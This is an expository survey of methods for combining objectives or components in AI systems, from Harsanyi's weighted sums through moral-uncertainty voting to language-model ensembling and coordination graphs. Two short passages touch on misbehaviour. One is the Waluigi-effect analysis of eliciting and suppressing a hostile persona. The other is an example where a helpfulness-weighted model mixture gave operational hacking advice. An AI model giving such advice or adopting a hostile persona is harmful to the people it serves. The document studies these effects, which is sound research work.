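The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that the right way to combine preferences is to add them. His argument has three premises about lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes. First, each component ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Second, the system as a whole also ranks lotteries by an expected utility of its own. Third, the system is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every component is. It follows that the system's utility is a weighted sum of the components' utilities, plus a constant. If the system also prefers any lottery that is better for some component and worse for none, the weights can all be positive.

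By the third premise, the system's utility for a lottery can depend only on the components' expected utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each component the average of its expected utilities for the two, and by the second premise it must also give the system the average of its utilities for them. The function from the components' expected utilities to the system's utility therefore always turns averages into averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

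The Nash product is an example of what goes wrong with other rules. Suppose two components have utilities of 9 and 1 for one outcome, and 1 and 9 for another. Both outcomes have a product of 9. A coin toss between them gives each component an expected utility of 5. If the arbiter multiplies the expected utilities, the toss scores 25, so the arbiter ranks it above both of the outcomes it could lead to. No system that ranks lotteries by expected utility does that. If the arbiter instead averages the two outcomes' products, the toss scores 9. It then ranks below a guaranteed outcome worth 4 to each component, which scores 16, even though both components prefer the toss.

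The economist Peter Diamond objected that it can be right to prefer the coin toss because it gives each side a fair chance. This objection has some force when the components represent people, but much less when they are a speed module and a battery module, which have no claim to fair treatment.

A more serious difficulty for AI components is that the argument assumes they all agree on the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning. Their agreement is a poor reason to hold the duel. Similarly, two modules could both prefer a route because their traffic forecasts are wrong in different ways.

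Even where the premises hold, the theorem does not determine the weights. A component's preferences over lotteries determine its utilities only up to the choice of a unit and a zero. Dividing Speed's values by ten and multiplying its weight by ten gives the same system, so a weight means nothing until someone has fixed the units. In the delivery table, with Safety and Battery each at a weight of 1, the robot takes route B if Speed's weight is below 0.4, route C if it is between 0.4 and about 0.57, and route A if it is higher. Harsanyi's argument supports using some weighted sum, but it is compatible with all three routes. Choosing among them also requires comparable scales, or a judgement that takes their place.

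### W-learning

Some arbiters do not combine the values at all and simply obey one module in each state. Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called W-learning for deciding which one. Every component i proposes its favourite action aᵢ together with a weight Wᵢ(s), and the system carries out the proposal with the highest weight. Each component that did not get its way then applies the correction

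Wᵢ(s) ← (1 − α) Wᵢ(s) + α [ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b)) ],

where rᵢ and s′ are the reward and the next state that followed from the other component's action, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The term in square brackets is what the component expected from its own proposal minus what it now expects, so the weight comes to measure how much the component loses when the system obeys its rival. Humphrys calls this strategy "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness".

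At the robot's fork, suppose Battery has the highest weight at first and the robot takes route B. Safety also prefers B, so it loses nothing and its weight stays low. Speed loses 19, so its weight climbs until it is the highest, and the robot switches to route A. Safety and Battery now lose 5 each, which is not enough to overtake Speed. The leader's weight has to stay fixed while it leads. Its loss is zero, so updating its weight would lower it until another component took the lead, and the lead would never settle.

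A component can learn its weight without information about which rivals it has or what their actions mean. Humphrys proved that, if the losses are fixed, the competition settles within as many steps as there are components. But the winner can depend on which component led first. In one of Humphrys's examples, component 1 loses 3 points when the system obeys component 2, component 2 loses 9 points when it obeys component 3, and there are no other losses. If component 2 leads first, component 1 builds up a weight of 3 and takes over permanently. If component 3 leads first, component 2 builds up a weight of 9 and takes over, and component 1's loss of 3 is too small to displace it. The system then keeps obeying component 2, even though obeying component 1 would cause no losses.

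W-learning also needs comparable scales, as the table of routes showed. Humphrys considered setting each weight to the number of standard deviations by which the favourite action's value exceeds the component's average for that state. This removes the units, but with only two actions, the better one is always exactly one standard deviation above the average, however small or large the gap between them. Every component that is not indifferent then has a weight of 1 in every state, so the arbiter cannot use the weights to identify the component with the most at stake.

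### Priorities with thresholds

A designer who can rank the objectives by importance may not need to weight them. Under *lexicographic priority*, the most important module chooses the action, and the next module only breaks ties, just as the second letter affects dictionary order only when the first letters match. In Arrow's terms, the top module is a dictator. In practice, exact ties are rare, so lower modules would almost never affect the choice.

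Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use thresholds. Module i permits an action a if

max Qᵢ(s, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ εᵢ,

that is, if the action is within εᵢ of the best one available. Lower-priority modules choose among the actions that all the higher ones permit. Suppose Safety comes first and Speed second. With a threshold of 1, Safety permits routes B and C, and Speed selects C. With a threshold of 0, only B remains. With a threshold of 5, Safety permits everything and the robot takes A. The units of Speed's values make no difference here, but Safety's threshold has to be in Safety's own units. If someone multiplied Safety's values by ten and left the threshold at 1, route C would drop out.

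Thresholds also make the choice depend on options that the robot does not take. Suppose there were a fourth route worth 6.5 to Safety and 0 to Speed, with the threshold still at 1. Route C would fall 1.5 short of the safest option, so Safety would permit only B and the new route. Speed would then select B, whereas the robot would take C if the fourth route did not exist.

Rietz and colleagues point out that giving the important objective very large rewards and adding everything up does not create priorities, because a low-priority module with large enough rewards can still dominate the total. Their method also uses a sum, but first replaces each higher-priority module's values with 0 for permitted actions and minus infinity for forbidden ones. The system learns the most important subtask first, then adds the others one at a time, choosing only among the actions that are still permitted. In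 simulated robot-control tasks, it kept to the priorities during learning, while the comparison methods traded conflicting subtasks off against one another.

### Arbiters that learn from a reward of their own

Bhat and colleagues suggested giving up non-dictatorship and making the arbiter itself a "benevolent dictator", but did not say how it should decide. Simpkins and Isbell's answer is Arbi-Q, in which the arbiter is a reinforcement learner with its own reward. In each state, the arbiter's action is to select a module, which then selects the action to take. The arbiter learns from the resulting reward which module to select in each state.

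The test of Arbi-Q used a simulated bunny in a 5 × 5 grid with food and a wolf. The FindFood module got a reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step. The AvoidWolf module got −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. The arbiter got 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. The experiment compared Arbi-Q with a method that adds the modules' Sarsa values, which is equivalent to Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition.

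Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten, as if the module had come from another programmer. The adding method settled at a lower score than before, while Arbi-Q's performance did not change. Arbi-Q's result follows largely from its design, because multiplying all of a module's rewards by ten does not change its highest-valued action in any state, and the arbiter does not use the module's values. The experiment confirms that the design works as intended in a small world.

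The comparison is weaker evidence that Arbi-Q makes better decisions. The arbiter's reward was the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both methods, so Arbi-Q was trained to maximize that score and the adding method was not. Someone also still had to set the tradeoff between eating and safety, by making a meal worth 1 and a safe step worth 0.5 in the arbiter's reward. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that it is not obvious how to write such a reward, and suggest thinking of the score in a video game or asking why the agent should eat or avoid wolves.

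Given a reward for the whole system, a designer could also train a single learner on it. Arbi-Q's table is only modestly smaller. If the arbiter sees the full state, its table for the bunny has 31,250 entries (15,625 states times two modules), compared with 62,500 for a single learner with four actions. The stronger reason to use Arbi-Q is that modules from different authors can go into a new system unchanged.

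Another drawback of obeying one module at a time, as W-learning also does, is that the system can never select route C, because C is no module's favourite. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address this with an arbiter that gives every module a weight between 0 and 1 in each state and selects the action with the largest weighted sum. With weights of 0.5 for Speed and 1 for each of the others, the routes score 12, 12.5 and 13, so the arbiter selects C. The arbiter learns the weights from the system's reward, so it can compensate for a module with inflated values. In their experiments, this method was highly robust to different reward scales and did better than Arbi-Q. On the arcade game Qbert, it played about as well as a standard deep learner but needed less experience. The method still needs someone to supply the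 reward for the whole system.

### Nash voting and variance voting

A reward for the whole system is hard to write when people disagree about what counts as good. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) treat competing moral theories as components of one agent. Each theory has its own rewards and a *credence*, the designer's probability that the theory is correct. They argue that a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence and not depend on the scale of its rewards.

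The first method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes for an episode. At each step, a theory can vote for or against each action by any amount, and the size of its votes comes out of its budget. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The theories learn how to vote through reinforcement learning, each maximising its own reward in competition with the others. The training is meant to reach a Nash equilibrium between their voting strategies, which gives the method its name.

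Ecoffet and Lehman tested the method on grid-world versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent uses a switch to divert it, in which case it will hit one bystander. A utilitarian theory counts all harm, so it assigns −X to doing nothing and −1 to switching. A deontological theory judges actions by rules and here counts only harm the agent causes, so it assigns 0 to doing nothing and −1 to switching.

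As X grows, even a fairly small credence in utilitarianism should be enough to justify switching. Under Nash voting, X made no difference. With only one decision to make, both theories used all their votes on it regardless of the stakes, so the theory with the higher credence always won. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw *Stakes Insensitivity*. It became less severe when each episode contained two trolley problems and the second value of X was unknown during the first. A theory with little at stake in the first problem then had a reason to save votes for the second.

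In another version, the agent has a third option, which is to push a large man onto the tracks to stop the trolley:

| Theory | Push the man | Switch (harms 2) | Do nothing (harms X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is a natural compromise when X is large, but Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor artefacts. Whichever theory had the higher credence, even by a small margin, could impose its preferred option. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw *No Compromise*. It occurs partly because the theories learn to counter each other exactly. When each theory sometimes faced a different, unknown opponent during training, the agent occasionally chose to switch. Training was also often unstable.

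Their second method, variance voting, does not let the theories choose their votes. It computes the votes from their action values and takes the action that maximises

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε).

Here Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, μᵢ(s) is the theory's average value over the actions in state s, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The variance σᵢ² is an average over all the states the agent encounters. Using this average avoids the problem that Humphrys's standard deviations caused by rescaling every state separately.

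Suppose X is 2 in half of the trolley problems and 10 in the other half, and the two theories have equal credences. The gap between the options is 1 or 9 for the utilitarian theory and always 1 for the deontological one. Dividing these gaps by the theories' standard deviations, about 3.2 and 0.5, gives a utilitarian gap of 0.3 when X is 2 and 2.8 when X is 10, and a deontological gap that is always 2. The agent therefore does nothing when two people are at risk and switches when ten are. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, variance voting responded to the stakes in the same way and chose the compromise in the three-option problem when the credences were similar.

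Once the variances have settled, variance voting is a weighted sum with weights Cᵢ/σᵢ. It therefore has the form Harsanyi's argument supports, and it never selects an action that is worse for some theory and better for none. But the weights depend on which options exist. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. Neither theory would choose it, but adding it in many cases changed the agent's decision from switching to doing nothing.

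Suppose that X is always 10 and the utilitarian theory has a credence of 60%. Without the doomsday option, the normalised gap between switching and doing nothing is 2 for both theories, so the higher credence settles the choice and the agent switches. Adding the doomsday option shrinks the gap to 0.06 for the utilitarian theory and 0.22 for the deontological one. Weighting these gaps by credence gives 0.04 for switching and 0.09 for doing nothing, so doing nothing now beats switching. Most of the variation in the utilitarian theory's normalised values is now between doomsday and the other two options, so the gap between those two is small.

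Ecoffet and Lehman describe this as a failure of independence. Their condition is that adding an option should not change the choice among the existing ones, whereas Arrow's keeps the options fixed and compares different preferences over them. Removing options that are worse than another under every theory would solve the doomsday case, but they saw no obvious way to extend that remedy to more complex cases. The extra option did not affect Nash voting.

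### Voting and bargaining in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train one model to be, for example, both helpful and harmless. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the typical approach: training a separate reward model for each objective and combining their scores in a weighted sum. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) warns that a simple sum can favour some objectives and neglect others. It proposes an algorithm that provably converges to a point where no small change to the model would improve every objective at once. This guarantee is modest, because all three of the delivery robot's routes would pass a similar test.

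Bargaining offers a way to select among such points. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes an algorithm that applies the Nash product to each step of a language model's training. For every objective m, it computes a gradient gₘ, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would improve that objective fastest. The update is a weighted sum of these gradients, and the algorithm looks for weights αₘ such that

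αₘ × (gₘ · Σₖ αₖ gₖ) ≈ 1.

The part in brackets is roughly how much objective m gains from the update, so an objective that gains little gets a large weight. The disagreement point is to make no update, which gives every objective a natural zero from which to measure its gain. If someone multiplies one objective's rewards by ten, its gradient becomes ten times as large, its weight falls to a tenth, and the update stays the same. This holds only while the weights stay between the minimum and maximum that the algorithm sets for numerical stability. Another drawback is that the method needs a full gradient for every objective, which takes a lot of computation for a language model that can have billions of parameters.

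Language models can also do the voting themselves. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), one model played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another chose which plan to put to the vote, and all three voted. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff. In games with GPT-4.1, majority rule passed 15 of 24 plans, each at one group's expense. Unanimity passed only two, and both benefited every group.

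Unanimity protected the groups from losses, but it also left them without many available gains. Ali looked for the cause in 60 more games under unanimity, using the model Qwen3-Next-80B, and traced it to the proposer. The voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, and a representative always voted no if its group would have lost points. But the proposer offered a plan that helped everyone in only 6 of the 60 games, although it had all the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three yes votes. When Ali also showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Two of the four plans in each game helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan in 30 games on average.

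## Combining the output distributions of ensemble members

The language models in Ali's games voted on complete plans. An ensemble can also combine its members' preferences once for every *token* (a word or part of a word). Given the text so far, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An arbiter merges these distributions, picks a token, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. How well a merging rule works depends on whether the members have different goals or share a goal but make different mistakes.

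### Linear and logarithmic pools

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the probabilities together, using the weights as exponents, and then rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

- linear: P(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(o)
- logarithmic: P(o) = (1/Z) Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^wᵢ

Here Pᵢ(o) is member i's probability for outcome o, the weights wᵢ sum to 1, and Z is the sum of the products over all outcomes. Suppose two members with equal weights give the next word "yes" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.001. The linear pool gives it 0.35, while the logarithmic pool gives it 0.046. In the logarithmic pool, a very low probability from one member almost rules an outcome out, and a probability of zero rules it out completely.

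A system that averages its members' *logits* is using the logarithmic pool. Logits are the raw scores zᵢ(o) that a language model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities with the softmax function, Pᵢ(o) = exp(zᵢ(o)) / Zᵢ. If the system averages the logits first and then applies softmax, the probability of token o is proportional to

exp(Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ(o)) = Πᵢ exp(zᵢ(o))^wᵢ = Πᵢ (Zᵢ Pᵢ(o))^wᵢ.

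Each Zᵢ is the same for every token, so it cancels when the system rescales, leaving the logarithmic pool.

The linear pool is equivalent to picking one member at random, with probability wᵢ, and letting that member choose the outcome alone. Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to save computation by running one randomly selected model for each token instead of running them all and averaging. This was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running the models in turn, with closely matching accuracy. The shortcut works only if the system samples its tokens, because finding the most probable token under the average would still require running every model.

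### When every member gains from pooling

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo ask whether a pool can leave all its members better off. A member's welfare is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the outcome. An outcome it assigns a probability of 0.6 is therefore worth −0.51 to it, and one it assigns 0.0001 is worth −9.21. A member gains if its expected welfare is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

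With two possible outcomes, two members that disagree can never both gain. If member i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the logarithmic pool gives it x, the member's gain is

(x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

A member that favours the first outcome gains only if the pool gives that outcome a higher probability than the member does. But the pool's probability always lies between the two members' probabilities. If they are 0.6 and 0.9, the pool's is 0.79, so the member at 0.6 gains 0.08 and the member at 0.9 loses 0.25. If the members favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

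With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every member. In the following example, two members with equal weights agree on the middle option, but each also has a second choice that the other considers almost impossible.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.979 |
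| Right | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | 0.2 | 0.010 |

Each member assigns very little probability to the other's second choice, so combining the distributions moves almost all the probability to the middle option, which both rate highest. Each member's expected welfare rises from −0.674 to −0.605. The general proof uses the same idea. Every member assigns a very high probability to one shared outcome, and each member has a private outcome to which the others assign an extremely low probability.

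Small changes in the members' probabilities can remove this benefit. Replacing 0.0001 with 0.001 and 0.3999 with 0.399 lowers expected welfare from −0.680 to −0.723. In both versions, a member gains between 0.16 and 0.17 because probability moves from its second choice to its first. But it also loses because the pool makes its least favourite option more likely than the member would alone. That loss is 0.09 in the first version and 0.21 in the second, where the vetoes are weaker. For some groups, no choice of positive weights lets every member gain. Even when a member gains, splitting it into sub-members can leave one of them worse off.

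The linear pool can never make some members better off without making another worse off. In the example, member 1 has an expected welfare of −0.674 when the random draw selects member 1, but −3.99 when it selects member 2, which often chooses the option on the right. The average is −2.33. The general proof writes a member's gain as

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ Pᵢ),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative. An average of different distributions is always more spread out than its members are on average. The weighted sum of the gains is therefore negative, and at least one member must lose.

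### Suppressing an unwanted persona

Lee, Kondor and Ngo apply their theory to the *Waluigi effect*, in which training a language model to be helpful, for example, can make it easier to elicit hostile behaviour. They model the language model as a logarithmic pool of personas, including a benevolent one, "Luigi", and an opposed one, "Waluigi". They prove that if training gives Luigi more weight while the model's overall distribution stays almost the same, an opposed persona must also gain weight to offset Luigi's influence, unless the personas aligned with Luigi lose some.

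This conclusion depends heavily on the limit on overall change. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, but the theorem holds only if that limit is tight compared with the increase in Luigi's weight. Training that substantially changes the model's behaviour does not need an offset.

A second theorem shows that bringing out the unwanted persona and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of a harmful outcome more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small permitted change in the model. The argument treats each persona as giving training a direction in which it can move the model's log-probabilities. The largest possible reduction is approximately the size of the permitted change multiplied by the length of the part of the harmful outcome's direction that the available directions can reproduce.

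Suppose the harmful outcome has a probability of 10% and this length is 0.12. Bringing out Waluigi adds a perpendicular part of length 0.16, so the total length becomes √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20. With a permitted change of 0.1, the largest possible reduction in that probability rises from 1.2 to 2 percentage points. There is no advantage if the existing personas already cover the new direction.

The proof is sound as a statement about small changes, but it gives little support for deliberately training a model to misbehave. Any new direction with the same relation to the harmful outcome would help as much, whether or not it came from a harmful persona. The comparison also leaves out the effort and danger of bringing out the persona. The paper has no experiments testing the strategy in a trained model, and it notes that its personas need not correspond to anything identifiable inside one. Any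 distribution can be written as a logarithmic pool in many ways, so no one can tell which personas a model contains from its output alone.

### Predicting and wanting

The unanimity results also assume that a member prefers outcomes to which it assigns higher probability. Lee, Kondor and Ngo treat log-probability as a language model's implicit utility because training raises the log-probability of the training text. But training adjusts the model's probabilities to fit a fixed text, whereas in their theory the member's probabilities are fixed and the pool changes what happens. For example, a weather model scores well by predicting a 60% chance of rain on days when it rains 60% of the time, but under the theory its utility would be higher if it always rained on those days.

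Changing this assumption can reverse the result. Suppose three members each give their own option a probability of 0.8 and the other two options 0.1 each. An equal-weight logarithmic pool gives every option a probability of one third. If welfare is log-probability, each member's welfare falls from −0.64 to −1.61. But the paper also gives a more general version of the theory, in which a member can want an outcome that it does not expect. If each member wants an option it gave a probability of 0.1, pooling raises the chance of that option from 10% to 33%, so every member gains.

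For models that developers have tuned with a reward, there is a better way to infer what the tuning favoured. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, consider tuning that maximises a reward R minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before tuning. With the most common penalty, the best possible tuned model π satisfies

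R(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + c,

where y is a complete response, β is the strength of the penalty, and c is the same for every response to a given prompt. The reward depends on how much tuning changed a response's probability, not on the probability itself. If tuning raises a refusal from 0.02 to 0.2 and lowers a detailed answer from 0.5 to 0.4, the model is still twice as likely to give the detailed answer. But the reward for the refusal must have been higher.

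The claim that every member of a pool benefits depends on the assumption about wanting, but the persona theorems hold without it because they concern only probabilities.

### Multi-objective decoding

The same formula explains how to combine models that developers have tuned for different objectives. Shi and colleagues call their method multi-objective decoding. If each model πᵢ started from the same reference model and had the same penalty strength, rearranging the formula and taking the weighted product gives

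Πᵢ πᵢ(y)^wᵢ ∝ π_ref(y) exp( Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ(y) / β ).

The logarithmic pool is the model that tuning on the weighted sum of the rewards would have produced. It therefore applies Harsanyi's weighted sum to existing models, and users can change the weights without retraining. The rewards still need comparable scales, because a model tuned on larger rewards has more influence on the pool.

The equation is exact only for complete responses, and there are far too many of those to compare. In practice, the system approximates it by picking the token with the highest weighted product at each step. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* how much this can change the result. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suited both. Multiplying probabilities token by token put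 too much weight on completions such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". Over 200 completions, the whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the model's probabilities after a prompt asking for a physicist and author, compared with 0.090 for the token-by-token scores.

The approximation can still be useful. When Shi and colleagues gave helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equal weight, their method achieved 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters. However, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that the system has to run every model for each token and that the models must share a vocabulary.

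Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found further limits in *Evolutionary Soups*, which tested several ways of combining tuned models on a task where helpfulness and safety conflict. The results of multi-objective decoding all lay along a single curve between the two original models. One problem is that it uses the same weights for every prompt, although a harmless question and a dangerous one may call for different balances. Kong and colleagues instead used a small network that sets the mixture separately at each layer of the model, depending on the text. This gave a better range of tradeoffs, but the evidence is limited because the main tests used LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and most of the competing methods were run only once.

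In one of their examples, the response to a question about how to hack a computer network depended on the weights. The system gave operational advice when all the weight was on helpfulness, refused and suggested legitimate security resources when the weights were equal, and simply refused when all the weight was on safety.

No mixture can go far beyond what its members can do. *Merge and Guide* (2025) makes this criticism of multi-objective decoding, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that it applies to their method too. On a task with three objectives, training a separate model for each set of weights did better overall than their mixtures.

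Other methods use value estimates instead of combining complete tuned models. *MAVIS* (2025) trains a value model for each objective to estimate the future reward from each possible next token, then uses the estimates to adjust a single reference model's probabilities. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed weights with a max-min rule, which prioritizes whichever objective is doing worst at each step. This rule still requires the objectives' value estimates to be on comparable scales.

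### Majority voting among models with the same goal

When models share a goal, their disagreements are errors, and a good rule should cancel them. Suppose the two members in the table are answering a multiple-choice question and the middle option is correct. Each member and the linear pool are right 60% of the time. The logarithmic pool is right 97.9% of the time, because the members make different mistakes. If the middle option is instead a mistake they share, the logarithmic pool makes that mistake 97.9% of the time.

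Chan and colleagues point out that averaging the members' distributions over whole responses can never beat the best member, because the expected accuracy of the average is the weighted average of the members' accuracies. In their experiments, rules that favour agreement, such as the product, did better than averaging and usually beat the best single model. The exception was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *When to Ensemble* (2025) offers a similar option at the token level, replacing the average with the geometric mean to penalise tokens to which any one model gives a low probability.

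Averaging token by token can avoid this limit, because one model may continue a line of reasoning that another started. Fu and colleagues combined two models that scored 79.8% and 79.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the ensemble scored 83.0%. Some of that gain may have come from considering only each model's most likely tokens, and from reporting results for the best weights they found.

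Majority voting is simpler and needs only each model's final answer, given without debating first. If three models are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of the time. But if exactly two are wrong on 45% of the questions, each pair equally often, and all three are right on the rest, each model is still wrong 30% of the time while the majority is wrong 45% of the time. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a majority vote's error rate is at most twice its members' average.

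The votes can all come from one model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes earlier work in which a vote among several answers from one model raised its GSM8K score by 17.9 percentage points. The benefit shrinks as the model's individual answers improve.

More voters help less when their errors are correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

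p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N,

where N is the number of voters, p is each one's probability of being right, and ρ is the average correlation between them. With no correlation, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. Otherwise it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. Another way to express this is that N voters are worth N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen voters are worth about 1.9, and no number of voters is worth more than 2. At a correlation of 1, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes, a vote brings no improvement over a single model.

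Tests on Colombian law suggest that such correlations can be high. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Correlated errors may explain the vote's lower accuracy, but weaker models could also have lowered it.

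Models from the same family are especially likely to share errors, and a large family can dominate the vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) analyses a remedy in which each family first votes internally, then casts one vote in the final count. This can help when the families differ in size and each is right more often than not, but it has no benefit when they are all the same size. In a linear or logarithmic pool, exact copies of a model add no extra influence if they split the original's weight.

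## Choosing together when each component controls its own action

Ten components with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, or about 9.8 million, which is too many to compare one by one at every step. This problem arises for a team of robots, where each robot controls its own action, but not for an ensemble of language models whose members choose each token together.

Most components affect only a few others, which makes the problem easier. Components that can exchange messages can often find the best joint action with a few hundred comparisons. If components cannot communicate when they act, a designer can train separate action values for each one, so that each finds its part of the joint action alone. The simplest ways of doing this fail when the value of one component's action depends strongly on what the others do.

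### Coordination graphs and constraint optimisation

*Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) gives the example of a warehouse section manager. Her payoff depends on her inventory, what she decides to stock, and the prices and special offers the sales manager sets. It does not depend directly on the customer support team, although that team's decisions may affect the sales manager's.

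Suppose the total value of a joint action is a sum of local payoffs, each depending on the actions of only a few components. A *coordination graph* represents this structure with one node for each component and an edge between two components whenever some payoff depends on both of their actions. This differs from Q-decomposition, where every component scores the action of the whole system.

Researchers also call this problem a *distributed constraint optimisation problem*, or DCOP. Each variable in a DCOP has a finite list of possible values and an agent that controls it, and each local payoff depends on a few variables. The task is to find the values with the highest total payoff. The problem is "distributed" because each agent starts out knowing only the payoffs that involve its own variables, and it exchanges messages with the agents that share those payoffs. A standard DCOP describes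 a single decision with fixed payoffs. In reinforcement learning, the local payoffs are action values that change with the state, so the components solve a new DCOP at every step.

### Variable elimination on a chain

Suppose three components form a chain, and each chooses 0 or 1. Components 1 and 2 share one payoff, and components 2 and 3 share another:

| Actions of the pair | Payoff for components 1 and 2 | Payoff for components 2 and 3 |
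|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 5 |

If components 1 and 2 each maximized only their own payoff, both would choose 0, for a combined payoff of 4. Component 3 could then add at most 1, for a total of 5.

*Variable elimination* finds the best joint action by removing one component at a time:

- Component 3 works out its best reply to each action of component 2. The best reply is 1 in both cases. It earns 1 if component 2 chooses 0 and 5 if component 2 chooses 1. Component 3 sends these two numbers to component 2.
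- Component 2 adds them to the payoff it shares with component 1. If component 1 chooses 0, component 2 can reach 4 + 1 or 0 + 5, which is 5 either way. If component 1 chooses 1, component 2 can reach 0 + 1 or 3 + 5, so the best total is 8. It sends 5 and 8 to component 1.
- Component 1 chooses 1, because 8 is more than 5, and tells component 2. Component 2 looks up its best reply, which is 1, and tells component 3, which also chooses 1.

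The total of 8 is the highest that any of the eight joint actions gives. No component needed access to the whole problem, and components 1 and 3 never communicated directly. If every component has access to all the payoffs, they don't need to exchange messages, because each can run the whole calculation alone.

The best joint action lowers the first payoff from 4 to 3. If that payoff were component 1's own objective, component 1 could gain by exaggerating it, just as a module can when an arbiter sums the modules' action values.

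### Induced width

In a chain of ten components with five actions each, eliminating one component requires checking 25 pairs of actions. Nine eliminations and a final choice among five actions take 230 checks, while checking every joint action would take 9.8 million.

Cycles increase the amount of computation. In an example from Guestrin and colleagues, four components form a ring in which component 4 shares payoffs with components 2 and 3. Component 4's best reply depends on both of their actions, so its message must include an entry for every pair of actions they might take. With five actions each, the message has 25 entries, and filling them in takes 125 comparisons. The message also links components 2 and 3, which shared no payoff before.

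The *induced width* is the largest number of other components on which any one message depends. It is 1 for the chain and 2 for the ring. With m actions per component and an induced width of w, the largest elimination takes m^(w+1) comparisons, so the number of comparisons grows exponentially with the induced width rather than with the number of components. Guestrin and colleagues interpret the width as the maximum number of agents that must work together directly on a choice.

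The order of elimination can greatly affect the number of comparisons. Suppose one central component shares a payoff with each of nine others, and those nine share none with each other. Eliminating the outer components first gives a width of 1. Eliminating the central component first produces a message that depends on all nine others and takes 9.8 million comparisons to compute, as many as checking every joint action. If every component shares a payoff with every other, no order reduces the number of comparisons below that of checking every joint action.

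### Max-plus on graphs with cycles

*Max-plus* is an approximate method for graphs that are too dense for variable elimination. All the components send messages to their neighbours at the same time, over several rounds. Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs*, write the message from component i to component j as

μᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σₖ μₖᵢ(aᵢ) ].

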